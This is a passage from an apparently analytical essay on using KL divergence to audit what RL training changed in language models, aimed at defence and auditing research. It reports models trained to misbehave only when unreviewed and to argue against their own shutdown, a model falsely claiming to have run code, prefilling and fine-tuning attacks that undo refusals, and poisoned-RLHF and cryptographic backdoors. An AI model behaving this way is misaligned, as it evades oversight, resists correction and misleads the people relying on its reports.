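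As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans would. Any limit on an agent's KL from the imitator therefore also holds for its KL from the humans. If the humans would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite KL limit lets the agent take it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, also proves that events extremely unlikely with the humans in control remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

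Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the method. The ideal version is infeasible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible. The agent asks for help less often over time but may never stop asking, which is a drawback if it is meant to work unattended. The method could also prevent an agent from finding good strategies that no human would try.

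## Measuring on adversarial inputs and hidden triggers

Attackers choose their inputs, so the frequency of an input in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to whether an attacker will use it. A natural summary for adversarial inputs is the worst-case distance, the largest distance over a set S of allowed inputs:

W(S) = max over x in S of KL( RL(·|x) ‖ base(·|x) ).

No average over prompts in S can exceed the worst-case distance W(S), so a small W(S) would rule out the rare changes that averages miss. But nobody can calculate W(S) for a realistic set of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a search that tests ten million of them covers only one in 10⁸⁷.

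### What a search can establish

The answer depends on what S contains. It could be questions a customer might type, any text at all, or any text plus an opening the attacker writes for the model's response. Each set includes the previous one, so the worst-case distance can't shrink from one set to the next. In the larger sets, the maximum may come from an input that doesn't matter. For example, given a page of random characters, a base model may continue the page while the RL-trained model responds with a request for clarification.

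Natural questions can expose serious failures even when S contains nothing else. Anthropic describes non-adversarial queries that a real user could plausibly type and that lead its model to seriously violate the principles Anthropic expects it to follow.

A search gives only a lower limit on the maximum distance. If the largest distance it finds is 2 nats, the true maximum could still be 40, so a weak search can make two models look more alike than they are. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for inputs on which copies of one model, running at different numerical precision, differ in their safety behaviour. Such inputs are so rare that standard tools, which mutate inputs without much guidance, almost never find one.

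Researchers can measure how strong a search is by hiding a known change and checking whether the search finds it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the responses. For example, one version left out obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. They also trained five controls without the hidden behaviours. They tried ten kinds of attack on all ten models, with 100 responses per attack. The attacks produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the two groups, so an auditor relying on them could not have told which models had a hidden behaviour.

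*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* turns this kind of check into a game. One team trains two image classifiers that perform almost equally well on harmless data, but one of them is trained on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour. The other team has to identify the compromised classifier with little or no information about the behaviour.

A strong search also exploits mistakes in the measure it maximises. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches in *WeirdChat* to find unexpected behaviour in open-weight models. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and they had to revise their scoring rules repeatedly. A search that maximises KL would probably have a similar problem with changes of format or language, so the responses behind the largest values are worth reading.

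### When a large distance is the goal

Refusal training is supposed to change a model's responses to harmful instructions a lot, and KL measures the size of that change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares pretrained models with their aligned versions, which had been through instruction tuning and preference training, on 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of them and the aligned version to none. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. By the two-group calculation, these changes require a mean KL(aligned‖base) of at least 1.2 nats per response for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma.

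An attack that defeats the refusal can bring the model back towards its base, which makes the distance smaller as the response becomes more dangerous:

| Base model's response | RL-trained model's response | Distance | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Large | Refusal training worked |
| Harmful | Harmful | Often small | Refusal training failed on this input |
| Harmless | Harmful | Large | Training introduced a new danger |

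A search for the inputs with the largest distance could therefore return mostly successful refusals and miss the attacks that work. It makes more sense to search for harmful responses from the RL-trained model, then run the base model on the same inputs to see whether the behaviour is new.

These results also complicate the small-update argument. A successful attack may be evidence that pretrained dispositions survived training, but in these two models those dispositions included complying with most harmful requests.

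### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues also measured where in a response the aligned and pretrained models differ. They took harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without its safeguards and calculated KL(aligned‖base) at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After those tokens, the aligned model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the pretrained model did. As with the openings of maths solutions, an average over the whole response would mostly hide this pattern.

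The opening has such a large effect because both models tend to continue a response the way it began. The aligned Llama started 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Giving the aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer made them respond harmfully over 50% of the time, up from near zero.

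Qi and colleagues suggest a reason why training has little effect on later tokens. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer, so the instruction-tuning data contains no examples of recovering from one. In RLHF, the reward depends on responses that the model itself writes. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises how it would continue from one.

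The changed opening is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. The fine-tuned model differed most from the aligned one at the earliest tokens.

Later work shows that the pattern depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This increased the KL at later tokens and often made the model more robust to attacks. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to reason about safety, reports a KL(aligned‖base) that stays high throughout responses on a safety dataset and is very low on a general one. The measured distance between these two models clearly depends on the prompts, and the developers wanted both the high and the low values.

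*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. Its aligned model and an unaligned counterpart differ most around the token that states the decision. But both differ sharply from the base model starting at the first token, because the base model begins answering immediately. A large distance from the base model therefore didn't distinguish the safer model from the less safe one.

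### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a rule that makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in its input. It is the extreme case of a model that changes greatly on rare prompts while its average distance from the base model stays small. If the trigger is a secret string, it may never appear in ordinary traffic, and the change then adds nothing to the average.

RL can install a backdoor if someone tampers with the feedback. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied five Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had trained with poisoned RLHF. The models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger.

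For one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether KL could reveal the trigger. They compared the model's distributions over the first response token on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. KL was not a reliable signal. The model usually began with "Sorry" on harmful requests without the trigger, but often began with "Sure" on both harmless and triggered requests, so the KL between harmless and triggered prompts was much smaller than the KL between harmless prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger.

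This experiment compares prompt sets on a single model, not two models on the same prompts, so it can't show whether KL(RL‖base) would reveal a trigger.

Another test in the paper does compare two models, using internal activations instead of KL. The researchers measured how far each poisoned model's activations were from those of the purely pretrained Llama 2 7B, and flagged any prompt with a larger difference than 98% of ordinary chat prompts:

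| Poisoned model | Harmful requests flagged, with trigger | Harmful requests flagged, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, the test flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that safety training and poisoning both change the activations, and a single distance can't distinguish the two effects. The distance also depends on the choice of base model. A trigger that switches off refusals moves the model far from a clean aligned model, but may move it closer to a pretrained model that would have complied without the trigger.

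The paper's main method breaks the weight difference between the two models into separate directions, ordered by size, and records how strongly ordinary chats activate the largest ones. It then flags any input whose activations fall outside the usual range. On the models with poisoned RLHF, it caught 99.8% of triggered responses on average and falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary chats. On one fine-tuned model with several possible triggers, it caught only 67%. The paper attributes this to trigger words that were common in the ordinary chats, but in a repeat with unusual words, the method still caught only 70%.

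This method is useful as a monitor because it can stop a trigger the first time someone uses it. But it can only find triggers that appear in the text it examines, so it doesn't solve the problem of testing a model before release.

### A trigger that no practical search can find

For some backdoors, even a very strong search will fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers, using digital signatures. The construction works as follows:

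1. The attacker creates a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures.
2. The attacker builds the signature check into a trained classifier, which treats part of every input as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers exactly as it did before. If it is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants.
4. With the private key, the attacker can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature. Without the key, producing one is computationally infeasible.

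The two classifiers can therefore give opposite answers on some inputs, but no efficient search can find any of them without the key, so every practical search would yield a worst-case distance of zero. The theorem assumes that the trainer is malicious. It also relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

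This construction hides the triggers but not the signature check, so someone who inspects the classifier's internals might notice the check. A second theorem covers an auditor who can see all the weights and training data. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

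That theorem applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent, the method that adjusts every layer of a language model. As a defence, they suggest verifying both the training computation and its random numbers. These theorems are much less worrying for a developer that controls its own training than for someone who downloads a model from a stranger.

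### Could ordinary RL produce a trigger?

A defender of the small-update argument can reply that somebody has to plant such triggers deliberately, and that there is no reason for ordinary RL to create them. This reply is strong for cryptographic triggers, because Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only manipulate the labels on training data can't install a trigger rule that is infeasible to reconstruct. The result also covers poisoned preference data in RLHF.

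The proof treats training as a way of learning the trigger rule. The attacker labels example inputs according to whether they contain a trigger, and training produces a model that responds differently to the two kinds. Anyone can then use the model's responses to tell whether a new input contains a trigger, so the model must have learned the rule from the labels. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training to recover any rule it does install.

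Kaneko found this pattern in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither attacker nor defender did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. Since deliberate poisoning can't teach a model such a rule, it would be surprising if ordinary RL taught it one by accident.

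But even without cryptography, any odd combination of circumstances could be a trigger that goes unnoticed because the test prompts never include it. A developer checking for accidents from RL has no examples of the trigger, unlike the defender in Kaneko's theorem.

Even models that nobody backdoored have behaviours that appear only in particular contexts. Chowdhury and colleagues found more than 1,300 patterns of prompts that draw out strange or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. Some patterns work on about 1% of attempts and others almost every time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave a Russian answer to an English question about a moral dilemma. More seriously, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user to end his life to save his family money.

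These examples show that hidden behaviours are not always deliberate. It is unclear whether RL caused these behaviours, because the researchers did not run the same prompts on the models' pretrained versions or on checkpoints from before RL. Doing so would be a good test of the reply. The prompts are ordinary sentences, so they are easier to find than a secret string and more likely to come up in real use.

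RL could plausibly make the appearance of a test a trigger, since its reward comes only from training environments. A model could learn a rule that applies in situations resembling those environments and behave differently elsewhere. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes looking for this by comparing how often a model refuses or complies when the same request is framed as an evaluation, as real use, or neutrally. Each request is worded two ways, and the model gives seven responses to each version.

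A difference could come from the model responding to signs that it is being tested, from ordinary sensitivity to wording, or from familiarity with the benchmark. According to the paper, behavioural tests alone cannot prove which. Running the protocol before and after RL would at least show whether RL increased the difference.

### Looking for the change without the trigger

Some auditing methods try to identify what a model has learned without first finding the input that reveals it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods on 56 models. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit to it. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from chat transcripts demonstrating it.

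*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the largest direction of change in each weight matrix, in the hope that it holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller directions hold the training to conceal it. The researchers asked each simplified model 15 questions about its unusual traits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting succeeds on about 40% of the transcript-trained models, so the method did not improve on it for those models.

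It also did worst on behaviours that depend on context, which are the closest to hidden triggers. Most of these models have just one hidden behaviour, learned by training a small add-on to the weights. On another model with 52 hidden biases, keeping the largest direction revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three biases. Broad RL changes many behaviours at once, so its effects would probably be at least as hard to separate.

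*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tests the same method alongside adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores, much like model diff amplification. Adversarial decoding performed about as well, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to hidden preferences, such as favouring a brand. It compresses the difference between a suspected model and its base into a small learned prefix that makes the preference show up clearly in generated text.

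Kane and colleagues use fine-tuning to detect behaviours that their ten attacks missed. They train a suspected model on obvious examples of a bad behaviour, without the trigger, and update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. When they updated 5% of the trainable parameters, all five models with hidden behaviours learned them more strongly than their controls did.

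The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues' search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters of a small add-on produced false claims about code at 64% of the level reached by training the whole add-on, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

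An auditor using this method still has to guess the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The share of parameters trained also matters, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many erases the difference. To investigate what RL changed, a developer could fine-tune the base and RL-trained models on the same examples. If the RL-trained model learned to deceive users much more readily than the base model did, the developer would have reason to look for a hidden change, even if the two models had behaved identically on every prompt tested.
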